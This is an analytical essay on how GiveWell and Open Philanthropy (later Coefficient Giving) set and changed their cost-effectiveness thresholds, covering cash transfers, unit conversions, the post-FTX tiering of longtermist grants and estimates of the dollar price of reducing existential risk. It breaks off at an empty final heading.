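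The new estimate for cash does matter in another way, because it raises the rough floor that cash puts under GiveWell's threshold. Cash at 3x to 4x was far from being funded at a threshold of 10x, but it is half to two-thirds of the way to a threshold of 6x. If the threshold fell to 4x and the higher estimate for cash were right, GiveDirectly could absorb a very large sum without GiveWell having to lower the threshold further. GiveDirectly estimates that it could have given out about $1.4bn over the three years from 2025.

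### What 2,000x means

Open Philanthropy used a different scale, which compares a grant with giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A threshold of 2,000x means each dollar must do as much good as $2,000 given to that person.

For health grants, the scale depends on the value of a DALY, a year of healthy life lost to illness or death. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* values a DALY at $100,000, so a charity that prevents one for $100 achieves a return of 1,000x. To reach 2,000x, it must prevent one for $50. The $100,000 figure sets the exchange rate between health and income, while the threshold determines what the funder will pay to prevent a DALY.

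Open Philanthropy assumed that a 1% rise in income does as much good for a poor person as for a rich one. For someone on $50,000, 1% is $500. A grant that raises any four people's incomes by 1% for a year therefore creates $2,000 of benefit, and it reaches 2,000x if it costs $1.

| Date | Threshold | Most it will pay to prevent a DALY | Allocation to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
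| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $83 to $91 | $350m for the year |
| October 2023 | About 2,100x | $48 | $300m over three years |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $50 | $175m for 2026 |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $100 | $1bn for 2026 |

GiveWell sets its threshold by the money it expects to have over the next year or so. Open Philanthropy had a large stock of capital, which its main donors intended to spend within their lifetimes, so it had to compare grants across decades. Berger and Favaloro described the ideal procedure:

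1. List every grant the funder could make in each of the next 50 years.
2. Adjust later costs for investment returns. At 7% a year, about $510,000 set aside now pays for a $1m grant in ten years.
3. Find the budget-clearing threshold for the whole list, as for a single year's budget.

Nobody can write such a list, so Open Philanthropy approximated it with a simulation based on rough assumptions about returns and future opportunities. The simulation suggested spending 8% to 10% of the remaining assets each year. Unlike an annual budget, this approach doesn't automatically loosen the threshold when there is a temporary surplus, but it makes the threshold depend on guesses about asset prices and grant opportunities in the 2060s.

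### Why the threshold nearly doubled in 2023

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy raised its threshold from 1,100x–1,200x to slightly over 2,000x, a figure it later put at roughly 2,100x. Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons. Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had decided to give a smaller share to global health than it had expected, partly because it saw more opportunities to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. It had also found better projects within global health and wellbeing, through new programmes in areas such as South Asian air quality and aid policy.

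The fall in assets explains less of the rise in the threshold than it seems to. When Open Philanthropy set the threshold at 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022, its assets were already about 40% below their level at the end of 2021, and by October 2023 they had recovered a little. If only assets had changed between those two dates, the threshold should have become slightly looser. Either the 2022 threshold was too loose for the money then available, or the shift towards other causes and the better projects account for most of the rise. Berger and Oehlsen said that the loss of assets prompted the review of priorities, so it may have had a delayed effect on the threshold through that review.

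By December 2025, Good Ventures' assets had risen roughly 50% since the end of 2023, but Coefficient Giving's threshold had fallen only from 2,100x to 2,000x. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) attributes the small change partly to new grant opportunities, for instance in reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth. The funder could spend more on these without accepting worse grants in its existing programmes.

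A rough calculation shows how much the new programmes must have added for this explanation to hold. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that value per dollar falls in inverse proportion to spending. Open Philanthropy has said that it expects roughly this for research and advocacy. With an unchanged list of projects, 50% more spending would have lowered the threshold from 2,100x to 1,400x. For it to stop at 2,000x, the amount the funder could spend at any given level of cost-effectiveness must have grown by about 43%. Spending may not have risen as fast as assets, which would reduce that figure, but the new programmes still had to be both large and cost-effective.

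Coefficient Giving estimates that they were. GiveWell's researchers are much less convinced, and the comparison between the two directly affected where the money went.

### Converting one funder's units into the other's

A donor that can fund two lists of projects should move money towards the list with the better marginal grant until the marginal grants on both lists are equally good. To compare its grants with GiveWell's, Coefficient Giving has to convert GiveWell's multiples into its own. Two of the figures it uses in the conversion changed between 2023 and 2025.

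The first is an adjustment for differences in method. GiveWell discounts weak evidence more heavily, but it also counts some secondary benefits that Coefficient Giving leaves out. In 2022 the two organisations evaluated samples of each other's grants and concluded that Coefficient Giving's method gave results 1.18 times as high as GiveWell's for the same grants. When they repeated the exercise with new grants in 2025, they still agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, with Coefficient Giving's estimates 1.11 times as high on average. For Coefficient Giving's own grants the ratio was about 3, up from 1.27 in 2022. Coefficient Giving weighted both organisations' researchers equally and raised the adjustment to 1.6.

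The second is the share of GiveWell's benefits that come from better health. Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health, relative to income, than GiveWell does. It had assumed that health made up 50% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, but after looking at a sample it changed this to 77%. The combined conversion factors are:

- Before: 1.18 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) = 1.18 × 1.125 ≈ 1.33
- After: 1.60 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) = 1.60 × 1.1925 ≈ 1.91

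The second factor is 1.44 times the first, so GiveWell's grants looked 44% better even though the grants themselves had not changed. The adjustment for method raised the factor by 36%, and the health share raised it by only 6%.

Under the new conversion, 9x on GiveWell's scale equals about 2,000x on Coefficient Giving's. Under the old one, it would have equaled about 1,390x, far below the threshold. In 2023, Berger and Oehlsen expected GiveWell's marginal grants to be up to 30% worse than their own and warned that the $300m might be their last large commitment if the gap persisted. GiveWell did not expect the support to continue after 2025, but Coefficient Giving committed $175m for 2026.

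Coefficient Giving had other reasons for giving GiveWell the $175m. GiveWell had raised $307m from other donors in 2024, less than the $421m it had predicted, which left better grants unfunded. Good Ventures wanted to spend faster, and GiveWell could absorb money quickly. But Coefficient Giving described the change in units as more important than GiveWell's lower income, and without that change the calculation would have favoured spending the $175m on something else.

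This was a large effect for a weakly supported figure. The two exercises used different grants and researchers, and Coefficient Giving could not identify clear reasons why the disagreement had grown. If Coefficient Giving's estimates of its own grants are about three times as high as GiveWell's, the new programmes that kept the 2,000x threshold strict may also be less cost-effective than they appear. Splitting the difference between the two methods is a sensible way to choose where to give when neither side can show that it is right, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. GiveWell itself puts less weight on these comparisons because estimates for speculative work depend so heavily on assumptions.

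### Grants close to the threshold

Open Philanthropy's funding for GiveWell's recommendations has risen and fallen much more than the rest of its global health spending. After the tightening of 2023, it planned to keep its total spending on global health and wellbeing at roughly the 2021 level. But it gave GiveWell's recommendations $300m in 2021 and $100m a year from 2023, so other programmes must have received considerably more.

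The reason is that a change in a threshold only affects grants that lie between the old level and the new one. Berger and Favaloro gave an example with two charities, each of which could receive two grants of $10m:

| | First $10m | Second $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Bednet distribution | 1,100x | 1,000x |
| Research on new malaria treatments | 2,000x | 500x |

A bednet charity can spend its second $10m in a new area where malaria is only slightly less common. A research charity may not find enough qualified scientists to hire, so its second $10m does much less good than its first. At a threshold of 950x, the funder pays for the two bednet grants and the first research grant. If the threshold rises to 1,050x, the bednet charity loses half its money and the research charity loses nothing.

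Other donors strengthened the effect because they already paid for GiveWell's best opportunities, so Open Philanthropy's money went to grants nearer the threshold. In fields where Open Philanthropy was the main funder, such as farm animal welfare, some of the best projects would have had no money without it, and those projects were well above any threshold it was likely to set.

Open Philanthropy also had less freedom to change its other spending. It gave programme staff multi-year budgets, and these commitments made up about 75% of its planned internal spending on global health and wellbeing in 2024. The threshold therefore mainly influenced whether to start new programmes and, later, the size of the next budgets. GiveWell comes closer to working down a single ranked list, so a new threshold affects its decisions almost immediately.

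So even if the threshold is correct, the burden of adjusting falls on scalable grantees already near it, whether or not their work has changed. Berger and Oehlsen recognised this, and committed the $300m for three years partly to give GiveWell and the organisations it supports time to adjust.

GiveWell's latest threshold change, from 8x to 6x, gives some reason to doubt that its returns curve is very flat. Under logarithmic returns, this 25% cut would allow a third more spending, but GiveWell expects only about a tenth more. That estimate covers the first year, though, and researchers need time to investigate grants they had previously ruled out. The curve may be flatter once they have done so.

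### The two thresholds in 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving loosened its threshold from about 2,000x to about 1,000x and raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175m to $1bn. It had tightened the threshold by almost as much in 2023. It loosened the threshold in 2026 mainly because it expected much more future giving, both from Good Ventures and from other funders (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If that money arrives, later donors will pay for the best opportunities and the threshold will fall, so it is better to fund more of today's opportunities first. Spending now also gives charities time to hire and expand before the new money arrives. Coefficient Giving added that advanced AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for this kind of giving later, which is another reason to spend sooner.

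The expected money depends on the value of assets that Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls extremely volatile, on how much of them their owners give away soon, and on how much of that goes to global health. In an invented example, a marginal dollar spent today does 1,000x. A dollar saved instead would do twice as much good if the new money never arrives and the threshold returns to 2,000x, but half as much if the money arrives and the threshold falls to 500x. Ignoring investment returns, saving is better only if the chance that the money never arrives is above one in three. Coefficient Giving thinks the new money is as likely to be far more than it expects as to be low or zero, and it plans to correct course later. It also calls the $1bn a one-off surge, so charities that expand because of it can't assume that next year's allocation will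 be similar.

GiveWell is now exposed to the same risk, because the $1bn from Coefficient Giving is about as much as GiveWell expects to grant in all of 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), by an operator of another global health fund who declares a conflict of interest, warns that the two funders now depend on the same volatile source. This also happened in July 2022, when a fall in the value of Open Philanthropy's assets reduced GiveWell's income too, and both had stricter thresholds than they had planned a few months earlier.

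As of September 2026, GiveWell's threshold was still 6x, and Coefficient Giving had announced no change from 1,000x. Coefficient Giving converts 1,000x to about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, which makes GiveWell's threshold about a third stricter. By that conversion, money moved from Coefficient Giving's marginal grants to GiveWell's would do about a third more good. Coefficient Giving expects the $1bn to narrow the gap, since GiveWell may loosen its threshold as it spends the money. If GiveWell doesn't, Coefficient Giving will consider making its own threshold stricter or sending GiveWell even more. The gap depends on the new conversion, however. With the factors from 2023, GiveWell's 6x would equal only about 930x on Coefficient Giving's scale, and Coefficient Giving would have reason to move money in the opposite direction.

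## How Open Philanthropy reset its AI safety threshold after the FTX collapse

Open Philanthropy also tightened its threshold for AI safety after 2022, but it had no figure like 1,100x to adjust in that area. Its staff followed general guidance about which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. The same guidance covered biosecurity and building the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy called these three areas "longtermist" because the work was meant to protect the long-run future, and later renamed the portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks.

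### The collapse and the pause

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its fraud came to light. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become a major funder of work on AI risk and pandemics. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) says Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy's estimate of the field's future funding therefore fell by more than half.

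Two slower changes were also reasons for a stricter threshold. Open Philanthropy's assets lost about half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. The field also kept growing, and Open Philanthropy later estimated that the set of projects good enough for it to fund had been expanding by around 50% a year. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that in earlier years a shortage of good projects had limited the longtermist staff's spending more than a shortage of money. A loose threshold had therefore taken little money away from better projects.

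On 10 November, Holden Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the funder would pause most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a new threshold. Staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet the new threshold, especially small ones, and Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments. The pause lasted about seven weeks. It delayed many applicants but kept the funder from spending scarce money on whichever requests arrived first.

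Readers of the announcement disagreed about what Open Philanthropy should do next. Jakob wanted it to spend considerably more for about a year, because projects that the Future Fund had already vetted were running out of money and extra funding could do an unusual amount of good. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had approved those projects when money was plentiful, probably under a looser standard, and that some might never find another funder. He preferred grants of about three months to help people move on. The two positions are compatible, because a funder that suddenly has many more good projects to choose from can have reason both to spend more that year and to reject projects it would have accepted the year before.

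### Ranking eighteen months of grants

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how Open Philanthropy set the new threshold:

1. The head of each team ranked the grants that the team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged these into one list, mostly deferring to the team heads.
2. The list also included a number of grants by FTX-linked funders, since similar requests would now come to Open Philanthropy.
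3. Some large grants appeared as several tranches, because the first $1m given to an organisation may do much more good than the next.
4. Open Philanthropy divided the list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and calculated what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
5. It compared those costs with the amount it could sustainably spend each year, and chose a cutoff.

The third step meant that a stricter threshold could shrink a grant instead of ending it. The first step was the most subjective. A team head can compare two AI safety grants from experience, but Karnofsky had to decide largely by judgement whether a biosecurity grant ranked above or below them.

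Staff ranked grants by asking which of two they would make if they could make only one. Taken literally, this question favours large grants. If one grant costs $10m and produces 90 units of good, and another costs $1m and produces 12, anyone who could make only one would choose the first. But the second does more good per dollar, and ten grants like it would produce 120 units for the same $10m. Karnofsky first defended his original wording, then corrected himself and said good per dollar was the better criterion. He suspected that most of the rankers had used good per dollar anyway.

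### From a stock of capital to a tier

To find a sustainable budget, Karnofsky asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. Suppose a funder spends a fixed amount at the end of every year and earns a real return r on whatever is left. The money lasts n years if the annual amount, as a share of the initial capital, is

s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

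At a 5% return, the formula gives the figures Karnofsky used, which are spending about 8% a year for 20 years or 5.5% a year for 50. If the funder spends about 5% a year or less, the capital never runs out. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical funder with $2.5bn and adds two shorter periods.

| Capital lasts | Share of initial capital spent each year | Annual budget from $2.5bn |
|---|---|---|
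| 5 years | 23.1% | $577m |
| 10 years | 13.0% | $324m |
| 20 years | 8.0% | $201m |
| 50 years | 5.5% | $137m |
| Forever | 5.0% | $125m |

Open Philanthropy started well below these limits. Karnofsky wrote that its spending under the new policy could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in 20 years. At a 5% return, that implies spending about 4% of the capital a year. He wanted room to grow because he expected the number of good projects to grow faster than capital over the next few years.

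For the invented funder, 4% is $100m a year. Until now that has paid for all the grants it wanted to make. Then another funder disappears, and its grants join the list:

| Tier | Own past grants per year | Other funder's grants per year | Running total, own grants only | Running total, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5m | $5m | $5m | $10m |
| 2 | $10m | $10m | $15m | $30m |
| 3 | $10m | $20m | $25m | $60m |
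| 4 | $15m | $25m | $40m | $100m |
| 5 | $30m | $30m | $70m | $160m |
| 6 | $30m | $30m | $100m | $220m |

With the same $100m, the funder can now afford only tiers 1 to 4. Only $40m of its $100m in past grants would still qualify, although none of those grants has become worse.

The choice between 20 and 50 years matters in this example, although Karnofsky considered the difference small. The 50-year budget of $137m covers tier 4 and more than half of tier 5, while the 20-year budget of $201m covers all of tier 5 and two-thirds of tier 6. The share of total capital that the portfolio receives matters even more. Open Philanthropy assumed that longtermist work, which had received about 30% of its money until then, would get 30% to 50%. If the invented funder's $2.5bn is a 50% share, a 30% share would be $1.5bn, and the 20-year budget would fall from $201m to $120m.

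The room for growth also doesn't last long. If every tier grows by 50% a year, funding tiers 1 to 4 costs $150m after one year and $225m after two, which is more than the 20-year budget. The funder would then have to tighten its threshold again, even without another shock.

### How much stricter the threshold became

Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would also fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, for instance if they took little time to investigate. Staff were to avoid implying that Open Philanthropy would support tier 5 projects for many years, since it might tighten the threshold again.

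About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over the previous 18 months, measured in dollars, would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Because some tier 5 grants would still be funded, Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have met the new threshold. He stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise.

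Haydn Belfield, commenting on the post, counted 142 grants in the public database for this period, worth about $235m; 40% to 70% of that is $94m to $165m. The ten largest grants made up more than half of the total, and one, $38.9m for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, made up 17%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how a few large grants were classified, and a researcher applying for $50,000 could learn little from them.

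Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before. Karnofsky had no answer, and said Open Philanthropy had ranked grants instead of scoring them largely because such figures were hard to produce.

Assuming logarithmic returns, as for global health, still allows a rough estimate. If the old list is cut to 55% of its cost, the marginal grant becomes 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as good as before. The factor is 1.4 at 70% and 2.5 at 40%. Berger's reasoning from the field as a whole gives a similar result, because under the same assumption the value of the marginal dollar should more than double when expected funding falls by more than half.

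Berger also argued that changing the threshold affects catastrophic risk grants less than global health grants, because the cost-effectiveness of catastrophic risk grants varies more. If so, doubling the threshold should have excluded few past grants, but the new threshold excluded about 45% of them by value. Either more grants were close to the old threshold than Berger suggests, or the threshold rose by much more than a factor of two.

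### Grantees below the line

Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to end support for more organisations than usual, but said it generally tried to give them time to plan. During the pause, it had also promised to prevent serious disruptions to its core grantees' work. As a result, the new threshold applied fully to new requests but only gradually to some existing ones.

People who had lost Future Fund funding could apply through a short form. The announcement, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might be rejected, because Open Philanthropy would judge them by the same standard as other longtermist applications. But it would also consider the benefits of stability and continuity. Giving weight to continuity is consistent with a single threshold if closing a project and restarting it later would waste money,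 because avoiding that waste is part of the grant's benefit. It would be a hidden subsidy if staff kept weak projects alive only because they already existed.

A funder can do little about a grant that pays for salaries except decline to renew it, but a building can be sold. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when its threshold was lower and FTX's large commitments made money seem abundant. It had agreed in advance with Effective Ventures, the charity responsible for the building, that it would request a sale if the venue was not useful enough to justify its cost. It made that request after raising its threshold, and the proceeds were to go to Effective Ventures' running costs and other projects.

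Berger thought he should have objected to the purchase because it harmed other people's reputations, but he did not consider its failure to meet the later threshold a serious problem in itself. He argued that if all of a funder's past grants still meet the raised threshold after its field loses half its expected money, the funder had been spending too cautiously. That seems right as long as the funder had reason to expect the money. Open Philanthropy had relaxed its standards partly because of its forecast for the Future Fund, which turned out to be badly wrong.

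### The dispute over publishing the tiers

Open Philanthropy published its percentages but not the ranked list. Karnofsky said he could give little public detail because particular grants defined the threshold. "Tier 4 or better" meant at least as good per dollar as the weakest grants in tier 4, and staff were expected to know some of those grants well enough to make the comparison.

In the comments on his post, the user weeatquince called for the full list and pointed out that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were much more open about global health. People starting new organisations could see which grants Open Philanthropy had made in the past, but not how strong a new proposal had to be. Publishing the tiers would let other funders find good projects that had narrowly missed out, and let outsiders challenge mistakes.

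Another user, Aleks_K, expected readers to treat a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation. Aleks_K also expected readers to lack much of the information behind the tier, and grantees to demand explanations. Belfield thought contacting 100 or more grantees would take up senior staff's time and could damage relationships. He suggested publishing the list of grants considered, but not their tiers.

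Jonas Vollmer proposed letting grantees choose to have their tiers published, and the heads of several organisations volunteered. He later withdrew the idea because he thought people would misread the results. A partial list would also make the threshold look stricter than it is if mostly grantees in high tiers volunteered. Linch, another commenter, joked about this problem by volunteering any organisation he might found, provided its tier was pretty good.

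A more modest proposal was to tell each grantee its tier privately. Peter Wildeford, who ran one of the organisations that had volunteered, understood that Open Philanthropy was not doing this. The case for private disclosure is strong, because a charity in tier 5 had good reason to look for other donors and could have started at once. But the disclosure would have needed a caveat about accuracy. Jason, another commenter, suggested treating the hurried rankings as accurate only to within one tier, and the difference between tiers 4 and 5 decided whether funding was secure.

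Secrecy also causes problems inside the organisation. A threshold based on familiar examples is hard to teach to new staff, and Open Philanthropy was hiring many. The examples can also go out of date. If AI progress makes a tier 4 grant from 2022 twice as valuable in 2025, staff need to know whether a new project must match the value the old grant seemed to have in 2022 or the value a similar grant would have now. GiveWell faced the same problem when it revised its estimate for cash transfers, but it could solve the problem by setting a fixed number.

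### Budget-based and value-based thresholds

Karnofsky thought a different method would be better in principle. Open Philanthropy would compare present grants with future ones, as in global health, perhaps by how much they reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe per dollar. It would then fund everything better than its "last dollar", the least valuable spending it ever expects to do. That threshold would be value-based, whereas the one he adopted was budget-based because he derived it from a reasonable rate of spending.

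He had tried the value-based approach and seen others try it, but none of the results had persuaded him enough to depart from his more informal judgements. He thought staff would do more good by finding and assessing grants than by refining the estimates. They could at least plausibly provide the ranking, because a grantmaker may be fairly confident that one research group is a better use of money than another without having any idea how much either reduces the risk of catastrophe.

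However, the budget-based method does not account for whether future grants will be better or worse than today's. Suppose that in the invented list the weakest grants in tier 4 do 8 units of good per $1m and those in tier 5 do 5. If the funder expects its last dollar to do 10 units per $1m, it should reject the weakest tier 4 grants and save the money. If it expects only 4, it should fund tier 5 as well. The method picks the same tier in both cases because the capital, the past grants and the 20-year budget are the same.

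A funder also can't use a ranking to decide how to divide money between AI safety and global health. Open Philanthropy could roughly convert GiveWell's multiples into its own units, but it had no way to convert between "tier 4" and 2,000x. It therefore had to assume a share for longtermist work before setting the threshold, and decide the actual share in a separate review.

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea questioned the choice of 20 to 50 years. Many forecasters had come to expect transformative AI sooner, so he asked whether Open Philanthropy should plan to spend at least its AI money within five to ten years. On that schedule, the invented funder would have a budget of $324m or more and could afford its entire $220m list. It would then have to decide whether tier 6, or something worse, was good enough in its own right.

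Karnofsky replied that even someone who expected transformative AI in well under 20 years might want to keep capital for the final period before it arrived, when it would be clearer what to do. A 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait was another reason to save some of it. He said faster spending could be right if projects below the threshold were strong enough, but after looking over the ranking, he did not think they were. His position therefore rested on a judgement about the projects' value as well as on the budget.

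By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had finished its review and kept the stricter threshold. It aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough grants that met the threshold. It had too few staff to expand quickly, because its spending in this area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while its programme staff had only doubled.

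A year later, Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, said that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its funding for technical AI safety research, to which it committed roughly $50m in 2024. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior specialists and disappointment with earlier grants. He also said that Open Philanthropy had not recognised quickly enough that more capable models were making this research more productive, because researchers could now test predictions that had been theoretical.

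A ranking of grants from 2021 and 2022 could not have shown that change, and may have made it easier to miss by using past results to predict future ones. A value-based threshold would have reflected the change only if someone had forecast the improvement, and hiring would have remained a problem either way. By 2026 the funder was on course to commit over $1bn in a year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* identifies staff time as the main limit on the funder's impact.

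## Putting a dollar price on a reduction in existential risk, 2021 to 2026

Karnofsky ranked past grants because he had found no estimate of risk reduced per dollar persuasive enough to do otherwise. Other people published such estimates, and between 2021 and 2026 they valued the same small reduction in existential risk at anything from $25m to more than all the money in existence, partly because they were answering different questions.

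The unit of risk is the basis point, which is 0.01 percentage points of the probability of an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. If $1bn of grants lowers that probability from 10% to 9.97%, the grants reduce risk by 3 basis points per $1bn, or one basis point per $333m. A threshold of 10 basis points per $1bn ($100m per basis point) is stricter than a threshold of 1 basis point per $1bn ($1bn per basis point).

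### Cotra's floor for the last dollar

A funder that wants to use its last dollar as a threshold needs a rough estimate of how much good that dollar will do. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described one such estimate in January 2021 in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

Cotra looked for a longtermist equivalent of GiveDirectly, a programme that could absorb a huge sum at roughly constant returns. AI safety was too small a field for this. Biotechnology is expensive and has many researchers a funder could hire, so she chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. The money would pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, rapid on-site detection, manufacturing, and stockpiles. The aim was to roll out a vaccine or drug within a few weeks of discovering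 a virus, rather than up to a year.

Her estimate assumed that the world will eventually be able to do this anyway, and that money brings the date forward, for example from 2041 to 2040. The benefit is then a share of one year's existential risk from pandemics. To illustrate with invented numbers, if that risk is 1 basis point a year and the technology removes half of it, having it a year early reduces existential risk by half a basis point. If the programme costs $10bn, that is a reduction of 0.05 basis points per $1bn.

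Cotra's own result was about $200 trillion per world saved. Saving a world means removing 10,000 basis points of risk, so the price is $20bn per basis point, or 0.05 basis points per $1bn. She called the estimate conservative, because Open Philanthropy would probably spread its money over several areas and thought AI work was more cost-effective. She made it to check whether the longtermist side could spend all of Open Philanthropy's money reasonably well if it had to. Grants at the time didn't change, because the funder was short of good grantees and far from spending its last dollar. Cotra had also begun a best-guess estimate for AI, based on ten programmes that would each take a tenth of the money.

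### Zhang's bands and the answers to his question

In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum how much their community should pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. He told them to assume a funder like Open Philanthropy that was not too short of cash. The answer could be used to rule out whole fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. At $100m per basis point, removing all of that risk would be worth $1m.

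Zhang's own answer was a set of bands:

| Price per basis point | Basis points per $1bn | Zhang's view |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | 10 | Fund it, if more research is unlikely to change the estimate much |
| $300m | 3.3 | Lean towards funding if it is urgent; otherwise do more research first |
| $1bn | 1 | Lean weakly against funding it now, but pay for research and seed funding |
| Far above $10bn | Far below 0.1 | Don't fund it, and mostly don't research it |

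The bands are looser for cheap or urgent steps than for large commitments that can wait. Zhang also wanted to give seed funding to work costing $1bn per basis point of existential risk reduced, because more money might arrive later and make that work worth funding.

He got his figures by working backwards from one project that people had come to see as worth funding without much new evidence, then adjusting for his own optimism and for the money he expected the community to have. A friend of his had divided all the available money by all the remaining risk, then discounted the result because the marginal dollar does less than the average one. With $50bn and Ord's total risk of one in six, the average is $30m per basis point before any discount.

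SoGive, an organisation that advises donors, later collected the answers to Zhang's question. They came from very different methods:

- **Oliver Habryka**, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a gut estimate of $1bn. He thought current projects were definitely better than that, but saw little hope of expanding them much at the same cost-effectiveness.
- **Simon Skade** imagined the community losing some of its $50bn. He guessed that existential risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 10.13% if it lost $2bn, and to 17% if it lost everything. The least valuable $2bn therefore removes 13 basis points, or 6.5 per $1bn, while the average over all $50bn is 14.
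- **William Kiely** started from someone else's guess that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants. That implied $34m to $340m per basis point if only the lives lost in the catastrophe itself count. He stressed that this was the wrong way to find the answer, because it assumes the cost-effectiveness it is supposed to estimate.
- **Zach Stein-Perlman** began with $50m. He then asked himself whether he would take $100m away from longtermist organisations in exchange for one basis point, and found that he wouldn't. He lowered his figure to $25m for well-directed money and $50m for longtermist money as donors actually spend it.

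### Three quantities under one name

A price per basis point of existential risk reduction can mean the cost of achieving it with today's marginal grant, the cost with the last dollar spent, or the value of the benefit. Zhang asked about today's marginal grant, but several people answered a different question.

| Estimate | What it mainly describes | Price per basis point | Basis points per $1bn |
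|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | A floor for the last dollar | $20bn | 0.05 |
| Habryka | Grants after a large expansion | $1bn | 1 |
| Skade | The last dollar | $154m | 6.5 |
| Kiely | Typical grants by one fund | $34m–$340m | 2.9–29 |
| Stein-Perlman, 2021 | Today's marginal grant | $25m–$50m | 20–40 |

Vasco Grilo, another Forum user, set a threshold by taking the median of six figures, in basis points per billion dollars: Cotra's 0.05, Zhang's 3.33, Habryka's 1, Skade's 6 and Kiely's 10 (both rounded), and a private answer of 1. The median is 2.17, or about $460m per basis point. None of the six people had proposed that number, which is the midpoint between 1 and 3.33. Without Cotra's 0.05, the median would have been 3.33, about 50% stricter.

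Grilo asked whether donations to a climate fund were a good way to reduce existential risk. He estimated the fund's score at 0.64, well below 2.17. One commenter objected that Cotra's figure was for the last dollar while the others were for the current margin, and that the last dollar was the better comparison. The climate fund's estimated score is about 13 times 0.05.

Grilo replied that money from Open Philanthropy and other longtermist donors is largely interchangeable, so their last dollars should do about equal good. He thought Cotra's figure was lower mainly because it was an underestimate. The commenter answered that a funder should pay now for a project it would eventually fund if the opportunity would otherwise disappear. That is correct for a funder with savings, but it doesn't justify giving to the climate fund, because a project's value can exceed a deliberately conservative lower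 bound on the last dollar's value without exceeding the actual value.

### What a basis point is worth

SoGive based its threshold on the value of the lives saved. It already used a standard of £5,000 per life saved for charities that help people now. With a population of 8 billion, reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. At £5,000 per life, that reduction is worth £4bn, which gives a threshold of about 0.19 basis points per $1bn at the exchange rate SoGive used.

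SoGive treated £4bn as a minimum because the figure excludes future generations. In the largest future SoGive considered, with 5 × 10^55 beings, a basis point of risk reduction would be worth £2.5 × 10^55, far more than all the money in the world, which is perhaps £10^14.

Nuño Sempere had shown in the 2021 discussion how much such figures depend on the discount rate. If N people live at any one time, each year of a person's life is worth X dollars, and the value of future years falls by a share d each year, then a basis point is worth

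0.0001 × N × X / d

Reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $333bn, assuming 10 billion people, $10,000 per year of life and a discount rate of 3%. At a discount rate of 0.01%, it is worth $100 trillion. Neither figure estimates the cost of achieving that reduction.

Most of the collected answers were far below SoGive's own range, and SoGive suspected that people had discounted their estimates for uncertainty. A reader suggested what seems a better explanation, that respondents were describing what the community could buy with its current budget rather than what the benefit was worth. In the terms used for health services, SoGive was comparing its own demand-side threshold with supply-side ones.

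A donor choosing between malaria nets and existential risk can use the £4bn figure, under which any project scoring above 0.19 beats saving lives at £5,000 each. The figure would be useless to a fund that can only spend on existential risk if nearly every application passed. SoGive made the same distinction when a reader asked why it hadn't kept its £5,000 standard. It said donors should value a life consistently when comparing causes, but could set separate thresholds for separate budgets.

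SoGive set its tentative longtermist threshold at the median of the collected answers, £750m (about $1bn) per basis point. Grilo's figure of 2.17 basis points per $1bn is more than twice as strict, although the two lists largely overlap.

### The estimates of July 2026

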